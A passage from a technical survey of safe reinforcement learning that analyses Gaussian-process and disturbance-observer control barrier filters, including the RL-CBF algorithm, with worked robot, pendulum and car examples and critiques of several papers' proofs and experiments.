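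N is the number of data points and δ the accepted probability of failure. B is an upper bound on the residual's norm, which measures its size and roughness and depends on the kernel. (The paper calls this bound η, which here denotes the barrier rate.) The maximum information gain κ measures how much N + 1 optimally placed measurements could reveal about the function. The theorem also assumes that the measurement noise has zero mean and a known bound.

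Because the bound covers all states together, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) could prove that the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, under further assumptions that ensure the filter always has an action available. At δ = 0.05, the 5% risk applies to the data set as a whole, so a robot is safe on every run unless its data set is unlucky, in which case it has no guarantee on any run.

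The 2021 paper tests its filter on a simulated car that follows another and is twice as heavy as its nominal model assumes. The final data set has 189 points, and the target confidence is 95%, so (N + 1)/δ = 3,800 and (ln 3,800)³ ≈ 8.24³ ≈ 560. With κ = 1, the formula gives β ≈ 410 before the norm term is added. A κ of 1 is low, since a single measurement in the wall example already has an information gain of ½ ln(1 + 9) = 1.15. The paper does not give the β used in the simulation.

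At 1 m from the wall, β = 410 would turn the standard deviation σ of 0.95 cm into a margin of 3.9 m. To restore the margin that β = 2 gives, σ would have to be 205 times smaller, which requires roughly 42,000 times as many measurements in the same place. Accepting a 50% chance of failure would only lower β to about 250, because most of its size comes from the constants in the proof.

Fiedler and colleagues report that control researchers therefore commonly pick a constant β by hand. The resulting controllers may work well, but the theorem no longer applies to them. There is also no principled way to derive such a constant from properties of the real machine.

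### Why data cannot confirm the norm

The norm is defined on the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + …, and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is the total of αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j. The norm is small for low, broad functions and large for functions that change sharply, because sharp changes require large weights of opposite sign. Bounding the norm by B therefore limits how large the residual can be (at most Bs) and how abruptly it can change between measurements. Without some such limit, the measurements would not constrain the residual at unvisited states.

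No finite data set can establish the limit B on the residual's norm. Suppose the robot has measured its slide every 10 cm and found a smooth curve. A 2 cm strip of oil between two of these positions would not change any measurement, but it would give the true residual a far larger norm. Data can only show that a proposed B is too small, if even the smoothest function that fits them has a norm above B.

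The residual may have no finite norm. Functions in the squared-exponential kernel's space approach zero at great distances and are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere. A function in the space that equaled 2 cm along the robot's stretch of floor would therefore have to equal 2 cm everywhere and could not approach zero, so a constant slide of 2 cm lies outside the space, as does every polynomial except zero. Functions in the space can approximate the constant on that stretch, but their norm grows without limit as the approximation improves. Adding a constant term to the kernel solves this case, but an engineer has to know enough about the machine to choose that term beforehand.

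### Tighter bounds

Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the 2010 result considerably in 2017, but their formula still contains the maximum information gain, which is hard to evaluate. Fiedler and colleagues replace it with a quantity calculated from the actual data:

β = B + R √(ln det(K + λI) − 2 ln δ).

R measures the spread of the noise, and λ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance assumed in the regression. The determinant grows with the number and variety of recorded states. Because β can be calculated only from the collected data, the width of the margin isn't known before training. The bound allows each measured state to depend on earlier measurements, which is necessary in reinforcement learning because the agent uses what it has already learned to choose its next state.

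To test the bound, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions and fitted each 10,000 times, with 50 new noisy measurements each time. For the squared-exponential kernel, β averaged 4.20 at δ = 0.1 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. The band contained the whole function in every repetition. The 2010 formula with κ = 1 would give a β of about 270 at δ = 0.1.

Those values of β are small partly because the functions had a norm of only 2 and the experimenters knew this. β includes the norm bound B, so overestimating the norm widens the band. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) measured this effect on a problem with a norm bound of 1,200. The Gaussian-process band was 1,090 wide on average, and doubling the norm bound as a precaution increased that to 2,158. The paper's own method calculates the highest and lowest values of any function that satisfies the norm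 bound and fits the data. Its band was 20 wide, or 24 with the doubled bound. The method needs a hard limit on the noise, and it still relies on a norm bound that data cannot confirm.

The theorem also assumes that the kernel is correct and takes its length-scale as given, whereas engineers usually fit the length-scale to the same data. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length-scale of 0.5 for functions generated with 0.2, the band failed more often than δ allows for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. Assuming too short a length-scale is safer because the bound stays valid, though each data point then reduces σ over a shorter distance. Another theorem allows for a wrong kernel if the most it can differ from the right one is known. That band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95, which is too wide to be informative because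 functions of norm 2 always stay between −2 and 2 when the kernel has height 1.

### Certifying a barrier before the controller runs

The filters above take h as given and check each action at run time. In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) use the learned model to construct h offline. They assume that the effect of the input, g(x), is known and learn the drift f(x). They form a box of possible model errors from the largest standard deviation in the region of interest. They then look for an h that is nonnegative at all starting states and negative at all unsafe ones. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) At every state in the region, some input must keep h from decreasing for every error in the box, which is stricter than the usual barrier condition. If each of the n components of the drift stays within its error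 band with probability at least 1 − ε, the system avoids the unsafe set with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A solver finds polynomial coefficients that meet the requirements at a finite set of sample states. It then searches the whole region for a state where the requirements fail, adds that state to the samples and solves for the coefficients again. If it finds no such state, h is certified for the whole region, and every state the controller can reach there has an acceptable input. But this process may never finish, and it requires a finite list of inputs.

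The test system was a jet-engine model with two state variables and nine possible inputs. From 35 noisy samples, the method found a quadratic barrier with a safety probability of at least 0.9839. This figure relies on simulation instead of the β formula, because the formula's norm and information gain were too hard to calculate. Jagtap and colleagues fixed the error band at ±0.05 and estimated the probability of staying inside it from a million simulated realisations. The largest standard deviation was 0.036, so this band corresponds to β ≈ 1.4. With κ = 1, the formula would require β ≈ 420 and a band of ±15.

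The paper does not explain what varied between the realisations. They are unlikely to be draws from the fitted Gaussian process, because at the state with the largest standard deviation about one draw in six would fall outside ±0.05. Repeated sampling from the known engine equations could produce a figure like 0.98, but this would be impossible if the engine were actually unknown. Jagtap and colleagues also infer from the continuity of the engine's equations that the norm is finite, but the equations are polynomials, and the space of the paper's squared-exponential kernel contains no nonzero polynomials.

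### An average condition for a ball of models

For systems that are themselves random, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the condition on the expected next value of h, as Kaypak and colleagues do, and learn the barrier alongside the policy. With the sign reversed and the scale adjusted, their barrier is at most 1 everywhere and at most 0 at unsafe states, and it satisfies

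E[h(next state)] ≥ h(state) − c.

So h may fall by at most c per step on average. A theorem from the 1960s limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps to 1 − h(s₀) + cT, where s₀ is the starting state. This limit applies to the whole run and rises with its length. With h(s₀) = 0.98 and c = 0.0001, it is 4% for 200 steps and 12% for 1,000.

The method estimates the barrier's expected value at the next state by a weighted sum of its values at recorded next states, with weights from the same kind of matrix formula as the Gaussian-process mean. In effect, the weights represent the distribution of next states as a point in a function space, called a conditional mean embedding. Majumdar and colleagues require the condition to hold for every transition model within a ball of radius r around the estimated embedding, which gives a margin of r times the norm of the barrier. Because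 the algorithm builds the barrier, one can calculate this norm, which is an advantage over the unknown norm of a residual. With the kernel used in the experiments, however, the margin is the same at every state and action, regardless of how much data lies nearby.

The experiments covered seven simulated control tasks.

| Task | State variables | Training steps | Violations in training | Stated safety probability | Average cost in testing |
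|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 17 | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 27 | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 | 0 |

Majumdar and colleagues compared the method with four algorithms that penalise safety costs with an adjustable weight. On the four-legged Ant, the method earned an average reward of 5,820, against 1,404 for the best of the others, and had no safety cost in testing. On the mountain car, it had the highest safety cost of the five.

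Training was unsafe, with about one violation every six steps on the Ant. The algorithm corrects an action only when the state is already unsafe; otherwise, it executes the policy's proposed action. This also weakens the stated probabilities, because the paper's theorem requires only that each state have some action that meets the condition, but the probability bound holds only if the policy takes such actions.

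The radius of the ball is doubtful too. The formula is (1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ)))/√N, where ζ is the chance that the true model lies outside the ball and N is the number of samples. For the intended ζ of 0.00001, the numerator is 5.8, but the experiments use 1 + √10, or 4.2, because they take the logarithm to base 10. By the paper's formula, this smaller radius gives 99.3% confidence instead of 99.999%. A second problem is that the formula comes from a bound for estimating one distribution from independent samples, whereas a dynamics model needs a distribution for every state and action. The experiments use the same radius of 0.09 for the inverted pendulum, with 4 state variables, and the humanoid, with 376, because both have 2,000 samples.

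## Adding a barrier controller to model-free reinforcement learning

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues introduced RL-CBF (CBF stands for control barrier function), an algorithm that uses the Gaussian-process margin while an agent learns. They present it as the first algorithm to combine barrier-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning and keep a nonlinear system safe throughout training. It has two versions. In the compensating version, a barrier controller corrects the policy's actions, and the policy learns as if the corrections were part of the environment. In the guiding version, the policy's proposed actions include earlier corrections.

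RL-CBF works with any model-free algorithm. Cheng and colleagues tried it with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). TRPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from data the current policy has collected, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. DDPG is off-policy, so it can reuse data from older policies. It trains a second function, the critic, to predict the long-term reward of each action, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher predictions.

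### One time step

At each step, the policy samples an action u_RL, which may be unsafe. The barrier controller then solves for the smallest correction a that makes the sum acceptable:

minimise ‖a‖ + Kε over a and ε, subject to

pᵀ(f(s) + g(s)(u_RL + a) + μ(s)) + q − β|p|ᵀσ(s) ≥ (1 − η) h(s) − ε,

a_low ≤ u_RL + a ≤ a_high, and ε ≥ 0.

The first constraint is the tightened condition for a linear barrier function h(s) = pᵀs + q, with a slack variable ε on the right-hand side. The second keeps the corrected action within the actuator limits. The constraint ε ≥ 0 is also necessary, though the paper doesn't state it. Without it, the large penalty K (the paper suggests 10¹²) would make the optimal ε as negative as possible, replacing every action with the safest one available.

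The robot executes u_RL + a, and the agent stores the state, the executed action, the next state and the reward. The policy and the Gaussian process stay fixed during an episode. Between episodes, the learning algorithm updates the policy, and the agent refits the Gaussian process to the new transitions.

For the robot at the wall, a single measurement at 1 m gave a speed limit of 0.63 m/s there. If the policy samples 1.5 m/s, the correction is −0.87 m/s and the robot drives at 0.63 m/s. If it samples 0.5 m/s, the correction is zero.

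### What slack does to the guarantee

The slack variable ε ensures that the program always returns an action. Because K is large, ε stays at zero whenever an allowed action meets the tightened condition. Otherwise, the program returns the action that comes closest to meeting it.

At 0.5 m from the wall, the same measurement gave a velocity limit of −0.10 m/s. A robot that can reverse meets the condition without slack by backing away at 0.10 m/s. If it cannot reverse, it has to stand still, which violates the condition by 1 cm, so the slack ε is 1 cm.

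When slack is necessary, Cheng and colleagues guarantee only the larger set h ≥ −ε/η, and only if the slack never exceeds ε anywhere in that set. The robot that cannot reverse cannot meet this requirement for any ε. Beyond the wall line, it cannot make the recovery that the condition requires, so the slack it needs grows as h falls further below zero. At the edge of the larger set, the missing recovery alone takes slack of ε, and the uncertainty margin takes more. The theorem therefore does not apply to this robot, even though the program still returns an action at every step.

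An engineer therefore has to record ε to know whether the guarantee applied during a run. For this reason, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* reports how often its filter uses slack. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured constraint violations on a simulated drone with a filter that looks 20 steps ahead. Agents trained with the filter broke a constraint on about 0.22% of training steps, which the researchers attribute to slack. Agents trained without a filter or a penalty for violations broke one on 82.8% of steps.

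### Learning from an action that was not executed

Cheng and colleagues argue that the compensating version keeps the robot safe but does little to guide its exploration. The learning algorithm updates the policy around the action it proposed, but the reward comes from the action the robot executed. Suppose the policy proposes 1.5 m/s at 1 m from the wall. If an update changes the proposal to 1.4 or 1.6 m/s, the robot still drives at 0.63 m/s and receives the same reward. The rewards therefore don't show whether a lower proposal would be better until the proposal falls below the limit. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the same problem in filters that switch to a fixed fallback action, where many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action.

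The guiding version adds all earlier corrections to the policy's output before filtering it. In iteration k, the robot executes

u_k = u_RL,k + (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{k−1}) + c_k,

where c_j is the correction from iteration j, and only c_k comes from the current quadratic program. In the example, the correction of −0.87 m/s from the first iteration carries over to the second. If the policy still outputs 1.5 m/s, the proposal is now 0.63 m/s, which passes. An output of 1.4 m/s would make the robot drive at 0.53 m/s, so the reward again depends on the policy's output, at least in that direction.

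Calculating this sum exactly is impractical because each earlier correction depends on the policy in use at the time. By iteration 100, the agent would have to store about a hundred old policy networks and solve as many quadratic programs in sequence at every step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network to predict the total earlier correction from the state, using data from the previous episode. The controller then needs only two networks and one quadratic program at each step, however long training lasts.

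Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) defend pure compensation in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns from the results of the actions it proposes rather than the actions executed. They prove that an optimal policy for this filtered environment, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof requires a filter that leaves every safe action unchanged and stays the same over time. RL-CBF's filter meets neither condition. With η = 0.1, it blocks a speed of 5 m/s at 1 m from the wall, even though the robot could stop safely after one such step, and it changes whenever the agent refits the Gaussian process. The theorem also concerns the final result of training, whereas Cheng and colleagues' objection is mainly about training speed. *FAITH* (2026) still trains its policy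 on proposed actions and holds the filter fixed during each policy update.

Researchers also disagree about which action to store for learning. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* shows that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered policy, which is the one the robot follows. However, corrected actions violate the assumption of on-policy algorithms such as TRPO that stored actions came from their own policy. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the options on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms. For filters that choose the nearest safe action, as RL-CBF's does, storing the executed action improved performance, but storing the proposed action with a penalty for each correction worked best. The paper classes RL-CBF with the methods that learn from executed actions, and recommends storing executed actions only for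 off-policy algorithms.

The dynamics model must learn from the executed action, because that action produced the next state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore stores both the proposed action, to train the policy, and the executed action, to train the model.

A policy trained behind a filter can also come to depend on it. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulation, one set of policies earned an average return of 214 out of 250 with the filter and 31 without it. Penalizing corrections more heavily raised the return without the filter to 211, but those policies still violated constraints. RL-CBF keeps its filter after training, so its final controller consists of the policy, the second network and the quadratic program.

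### What the theorems cover

The safety theorem guarantees forward invariance with probability 1 − δ if the quadratic program never needs slack at a safe state, although that probability does not extend to a whole run (see *Gaussian-process margins and what their probability covers*). The second network doesn't affect this result, because the quadratic program filters every proposal it receives. If the network predicts earlier corrections poorly, the filter just has more to correct.

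The performance theorem applies to TRPO. Let J be a policy's expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Let Δ be TRPO's limit on the size of an update, and let λ be the largest average gain or loss, at any state, from choosing one action by the new proposal instead of the old policy. Then

J(new proposal) ≥ J(previous policy) − 2λγΔ/(1 − γ)².

This limits how much worse the policy can get in one update but does not guarantee improvement. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the permitted loss is 198λ.

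The bound also applies to the proposal before the last correction c_k, rather than to what the robot executes. Cheng and colleagues expect this difference to disappear as c_k shrinks towards zero during training. They acknowledge that the bound is not guaranteed to hold once the second network replaces the exact sum, so it does not cover the algorithm they tested.

The proof has two problems even for the exact version. It treats each correction as a function of the state alone, which would shift all the policy's actions in that state by the same amount. But the quadratic program lowers a sample of 1.5 m/s by 0.87 and leaves a sample of 0.5 m/s unchanged. Every sample above the limit of 0.63 m/s becomes exactly 0.63 m/s, which no shift of the original distribution can produce. The proof also takes TRPO's limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policies and applies the same number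 to the total variation distance. A divergence of 0.01 permits a total variation of about 0.07, which would make the permitted loss seven times larger.

### The pendulum and the five cars

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF on two simulated tasks and compared it with TRPO and DDPG alone. In the first task, the agent balances an inverted pendulum by applying a torque between −15 and 15. The pendulum has mass 1 and length 1, but the nominal model sets both to 1.4. The safe set consists of angles within 1 radian of upright.

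Both versions of RL-CBF, one built on TRPO and the other on DDPG, kept the pendulum in this range throughout training and quickly came close to the best possible reward. TRPO and DDPG alone went far outside it, and they only sometimes found an equally good controller, and more slowly. In a representative run, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe range under the first RL-CBF policy. By the last iteration, the pendulum moved quickly to upright and the filter made no corrections.

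In the second task, five cars drive in a line and the agent controls the acceleration of the fourth. The reward penalises fuel use and gaps under 3 m, while the barrier enforces a minimum gap of 2 m. The nominal model omits the car's drag and has slightly wrong values for how the other drivers respond to speed and distance. Every car's acceleration also contains random noise.

The RL-CBF agents never broke the 2 m limit, whereas almost all runs with TRPO or DDPG alone had collisions, even late in training. The TRPO version of RL-CBF also learned faster than TRPO alone and earned more reward. The DDPG version never found a good driving policy but still avoided collisions, which supports the claim that safety does not depend on how well the agent learns.

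The comparison does not show which part of RL-CBF made learning faster, because RL-CBF had a nominal model, a filter and a second network that TRPO and DDPG all lacked. The paper never tests the compensating version, so its experiments provide no evidence that guiding works better than compensating.

The car task also makes it easy for the filter to find a safe action, because the appendix lists acceleration limits of −100 and 100, apparently in metres per second squared. These limits are about ten times gravitational acceleration, far more than a car's brakes can deliver.

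### A residual that depends on the torque

Cheng and colleagues assume that the residual depends only on the state. Their own pendulum equations contradict this. The angular velocity changes in each step by

δt (3g/(2l) sin θ + 3u/(ml²)),

where θ is the angle from upright, u the torque, m the mass, l the length, g gravity and δt the time step. With the true values, the factor on the torque is 3. In the nominal model, it is 3/(1.4 × 1.4²) = 3/2.744, or about 1.09. Subtracting the nominal change from the true one gives the residual in the angular velocity:

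δt (0.43 g sin θ + 1.91 u).

The angle has the same residual multiplied by another δt. Both residuals contain u, so no function of the state alone can represent them. The paper gives no values for g or δt, but if g = 10 m/s², the torque accounts for most of the error.

| Contribution to angular acceleration (rad/s²) | True | Nominal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity at 1 radian | 12.6 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
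| Full torque of 15 | 45.0 | 16.4 | 28.6 |

Before any learning, the filter can allow a torque that violates the barrier condition on the true pendulum. This example uses h = 1 − θ, η = 0.1 and a time step of 0.05 s, with no uncertainty margin. The pendulum is at rest at 0.5 radians, so h = 0.5 and the next value must be at least 0.45. On the nominal model, an outward torque of 13.6 just meets the condition. On the true pendulum, the same torque reduces h to 0.38, below the required 0.45, and leaves the pendulum moving outward at 2.4 rad/s.

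The next value of h must now be at least 0.342. The nominal model predicts that even the full inward torque will leave h at 0.285, so the program has to use slack. But the true pendulum responds almost three times as strongly to the inward torque, and h falls only to 0.351, which satisfies the condition. The filter, which had passed an unsafe action in the first step, therefore underestimated the effect of its correction in the second.

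The Gaussian process cannot remove this error, because its training targets depend on the torque the agent applied when it collected the data. Suppose the earlier controller usually applied an inward torque of 5 at 0.5 radians. The measured residual there is −0.019 radians, so the Gaussian process predicts that the pendulum will be closer to upright than the nominal model suggests. If a new policy proposes an outward torque of 10, the true residual is +0.053 radians. The learned correction then has the wrong sign, so it makes the filter more permissive when it should be stricter.

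If the policy applies different torques at the same angle and speed, the measured residuals vary. A Gaussian process that takes only the state as input treats this variation as measurement noise, so more data reduce σ even though the next torque can still produce a very different residual. This experiment therefore gives no basis for the safety theorem's assumption that the true residual lies within βσ of the prediction.

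The pendulum stayed safe anyway, perhaps because the real motor was stronger than the nominal model predicted, which made inward corrections more effective than expected. If the model had overestimated the motor's strength, corrections near the edge would have been too weak, but the experiment didn't test that case.

The car task fits the assumption better because its residual does not depend on the agent's action. The missing drag depends on the controlled car's speed, and the errors about its neighbours depend on speeds and gaps. But the accelerations also contain random noise, which is drawn anew at every step. The quantity σ(s) measures uncertainty about the fixed residual, and the tightened condition has no separate term for this noise.

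### An assumed safe set and a short memory

Cheng and colleagues assume that the engineer supplies a valid safe set, one in which some allowed action always keeps the system safe, and they call this assumption significant. The pendulum's angle range alone is not a valid safe set, because at 0.95 radians and an outward speed above about 2.6 rad/s, even the full inward torque cannot keep the true pendulum below 1 radian, using the same values of g and δt. A valid set would also have to limit the speed.

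Keeping only the latest 1,000 or so transitions also leaves the filter with little information about states the agent no longer visits. As pendulum training progresses, the data shift from near the edge of the safe range to near upright, so σ rises again at the edge. If a disturbance then pushes the pendulum outward, the filter's margin is widest where it must intervene, and it may find no torque that satisfies the condition.

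### Independent tests

Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, implemented the Gaussian-process method as a baseline. They tested it on a simulated unicycle robot steering around obstacles and a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane. Unlike the original experiments, theirs produced many violations. The table shows the violation rate in successive blocks of training, each 50 episodes for the unicycle and 500 for the quadrotor.

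| Task | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 12.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor | 91.4% | 79.6% | 59.8% | 40.4% |
| Quadrotor, starting from a policy trained on the nominal model | 30.8% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 7.8% |

Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan attribute the baseline's violations to its confidence multiplier, β. They say it is incorrect to choose β from the desired confidence level alone, because this can underestimate the error, especially when data are scarce. The falling violation rates fit that explanation, but their own method, which uses no Gaussian process, also had violations in 15.8% of the first quadrotor block. They suspect that their barrier function was not valid under the motor limits, which would have affected the baseline too. Their barrier functions were also quadratic in position, whereas RL-CBF's program requires linear ones, so the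 baseline cannot have been an exact copy of RL-CBF.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) provides the comparison missing from the original paper by training agents behind the same filter with and without a second network that predicts the filter's corrections. On a unicycle task, both agents learned a good policy. On a version of the five-car task, the agent without the second network failed to learn anything useful in several of ten runs. Emam and colleagues point out that the filter can make the car brake or accelerate sharply, which looks like a sudden jump in the dynamics if the learning algorithm doesn't account for the filter. None of their runs violated a safety constraint.

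This result supports guiding over compensation alone when the filter intervenes abruptly. Emam and colleagues still object to the second network, because inaccurate predictions of the corrections could harm learning. They also criticise the restriction to linear barrier functions. Their method avoids the second network by differentiating through the quadratic program, so the policy update accounts for the correction directly.

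## Training through the filter and replacing the learned model

RL-CBF's second network only approximated the filter's corrections, and its Gaussian process had wide margins wherever the agent had little data. Some later designs address the first weakness by training the policy through the filter itself, while others address the second by removing the learned dynamics model from the barrier condition. The real system still differs from any model, so each design's guarantee depends on how it accounts for that difference.

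### A filter inside the policy

Emam and colleagues work in continuous time, with dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x). One Gaussian process per state variable predicts each component of the residual d, and the intervals μᵢ ± βσᵢ together form a box of possible errors. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every error in the box. Because the condition is linear in d, the worst error is at a corner, where it changes dh/dt by

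∇h·μ − β Σᵢ |∂h/∂xᵢ| σᵢ.

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, which gives its slope in each direction. For a linear barrier function the gradient is constant, and the margin has the same form as in RL-CBF. The continuous-time condition uses only the gradient at the current state, so it stays linear in the action even when h is curved. The filter can therefore handle round obstacles with a quadratic program, provided the controller solves it often enough to stay safe between solutions. The confidence level still applies to each point separately.

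To train the policy, Emam and colleagues treat the quadratic program as its last layer. The solution of the program satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these equations shows how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. If one constraint is active and v is the unit vector along L_g h, the derivative is

I − vvᵀ,

and if the filter does not intervene, it is simply the identity matrix I. The critic learns the value of executed actions, and the derivative translates its preferences into changes to the proposed action. The second network is then unnecessary, because the update uses the filter's exact response instead of a learned imitation. Training takes more computation, since each update solves a batch of quadratic programs, but the robot still solves only one per step.

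The experiments compared this method with two baselines that used the same robust filter, one with a second network and one without. On the unicycle task, the differentiable filter learned only slightly faster than the baselines. Emam and colleagues explain that the filter's corrections vary smoothly around circular obstacles, so the baselines could learn them easily. On the car-following task, the differentiable filter needed far fewer episodes than either baseline. In both tasks, the model error does not depend on the agent's action. In the unicycle task, the error comes from a simulated slope that pushes the unicycle by an amount that depends on its heading. In the car-following task, the nominal model is wrong only about the cars the agent does not control.

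Training behind a filter also teaches the critic to assign low values to places near the training obstacles, even after the obstacles have moved. The differentiable agent reached the goal in 17% of 200 new obstacle layouts, compared with 21% for a baseline and 81% for an agent trained without obstacles. Emam and colleagues raised the success rate to 63% by leaving the filter's corrections out of the critic's estimate of future reward, while the filter still corrected every executed action.

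### Where the gradient disappears

The matrix I − vvᵀ removes the part of the gradient that points across the constraint boundary. A robot that can move both towards a wall and along it can still learn to move faster along the wall, but the gradient towards the wall is zero while the filter caps its approach speed. Differentiating through the filter therefore does not solve the problem that Cheng and colleagues raised about compensation alone.

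Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. If the agent treats the filter as part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to all proposals that the filter corrects to the same action. If the agent treats the filter as part of the policy, the filter's derivative is zero in the direction from one of these proposals to another. Both approaches have the same optimal value function, and for some algorithms with stochastic policies they produce identical updates.

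For deterministic policies, training through the filter differs from treating it as part of the environment. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. An imperfect critic may still have a useful gradient, whereas the filter's derivative is always zero across the boundary. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which pushes the policy's proposals back towards the safe set. With suitable penalties, training through the filter matched or outperformed treating it as part of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) had already shown that simple corrections keep policy gradients unbiased when a filter changes the actions.

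This analysis complicates the car-following result. The agent there controls a single acceleration, so the derivative through the filter is practically zero whenever the filter intervenes. The faster learning may come mainly from training the critic on executed actions, which means it does not have to learn the filter's abrupt braking as a jump in the dynamics. Emam and colleagues made both changes together, so their experiment does not separate the two effects.

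### Estimating the error as it happens

A disturbance observer estimates the current model error from recent measurements, without learning how the error varies across states. It runs the nominal model alongside the robot and attributes any difference between the predicted and measured states to a disturbance. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan use the predictor

dx̂/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + d̂ − c x̃, with x̃ = x̂ − x.

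Here x̂ is the predicted state, x̃ is the prediction error, d̂ is the estimated disturbance and c is a positive constant. Every T seconds, the observer sets

d̂ = −c x̃ / (e^{cT} − 1)

and holds this value until the next update. For small T, this is roughly the prediction error divided by the time it took to build up, with the sign reversed.

Suppose the sloping floor moves the robot towards the wall at 0.2 m/s, with T = 0.01 s and c = 1 per second. After the first interval, the robot is about 2 mm closer to the wall than predicted, and the observer estimates a slide of 0.198 m/s. The shortfall comes from the term −c x̃, which pulls the prediction towards the measurement.

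The filter adds this estimate to the nominal prediction and subtracts a margin for the estimation error. Calculating the margin requires two numbers in advance: a Lipschitz constant l, which limits how much the disturbance can change per unit change in state, and a bound b on its size at the origin. From these come θ = l max‖x‖ + b, a limit on the disturbance anywhere, and ρ, the fastest it can change as the robot moves, which is l times the robot's greatest possible speed through the state space. After the first interval, the error is at most

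E = 2√n ρT + √n (1 − e^{−cT}) θ,

where n is the number of state variables. The first term covers changes in the disturbance since the last measurements, and the second covers the shortfall in the estimate. Both shrink to zero with T.

For the robot at the wall, let l be 0.1 m/s per metre, b be 0.2 m/s, the largest gap be 1 m and the top nominal speed be 1 m/s. Then θ = 0.3 m/s, ρ = 0.13 m/s² and E is about 0.006 m/s. At 1 m from the wall, the filter allows 0.796 m/s, just under the 0.80 m/s it would allow if the slide were known exactly. The Gaussian process with one measurement at the same place allowed 0.63 m/s.

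This small margin depends on l, which an engineer cannot confirm from data, just as one cannot confirm the norm bound of a Gaussian process. The bound also ignores measurement noise. With T = 0.01 s, a 1 mm error in the measured position changes the estimate by about 0.1 m/s, far more than E, so an engineer cannot keep shortening the interval. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan find the formula too conservative in most cases and suggest taking a tighter bound from simulations of a few chosen disturbances, but the proof does not cover a bound obtained this way.

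The disturbance must also depend only on the state, but the error of the motor that runs 30% fast grows with the command. At a command of 0.2 m/s, the observer correctly estimates an error of 0.06 m/s. If the policy then commands 1 m/s at 1 m from the wall, the filter reduces this to about 0.93 m/s, and the robot moves at about 1.2 m/s until the observer updates. Faster updates shorten this violation but do not prevent it.

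A small margin at run time also doesn't ensure that an acceptable action exists. The theorem requires an acceptable action to exist under h even with a margin of θ plus twice the largest estimation error. Before the first update, that error can be as large as θ, so the required margin is 3θ. The robot at the wall must therefore be able to reverse at 0.9 m/s.

### The observer against the Gaussian process

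Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan tested the observer against their Gaussian-process baseline, whose violations fell only gradually during training. In five trials on the unicycle, the agent with the observer never violated a constraint and converged within 60 episodes, while the baseline needed at least 90.

On the quadrotor, the observer agent's violation rate fell from 15.8% in the first 500 episodes to 2.6%, 0.2% and zero in the next three blocks of 500, while the baseline's rate was still 40.4% in the last block. The observer agent converged in under 2,000 episodes, while in most trials the baseline had not found an equally good policy after 6,000. The observer's estimates were within 5% of the true disturbance from the start. The Gaussian process still had larger errors after 600,000 steps, and its training took at least three times as much computing time.

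These results show that an observer can be useful before an agent has collected much data. They do not confirm the safety theorem on the quadrotor, where the barrier function may not have been valid. A Gaussian-process filter with a larger confidence multiplier might also have had fewer violations but behaved more cautiously.

An observer does not store where errors occurred, so it has to estimate the slip again each time the robot returns to a slippery patch. It also cannot supply simulated trajectories for training, whereas the learned dynamics do in a variant of Emam and colleagues' method.

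### A residual network with an observer

*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2024) combines the two approaches. A neural network learns corrections to both f and g, so it can represent an error that grows with the action, such as one caused by a fast motor. The observer estimates the remaining error, including the effects of outside forces such as wind. The learned corrections leave less error for the observer to estimate, and the observer compensates while the network is still inaccurate.

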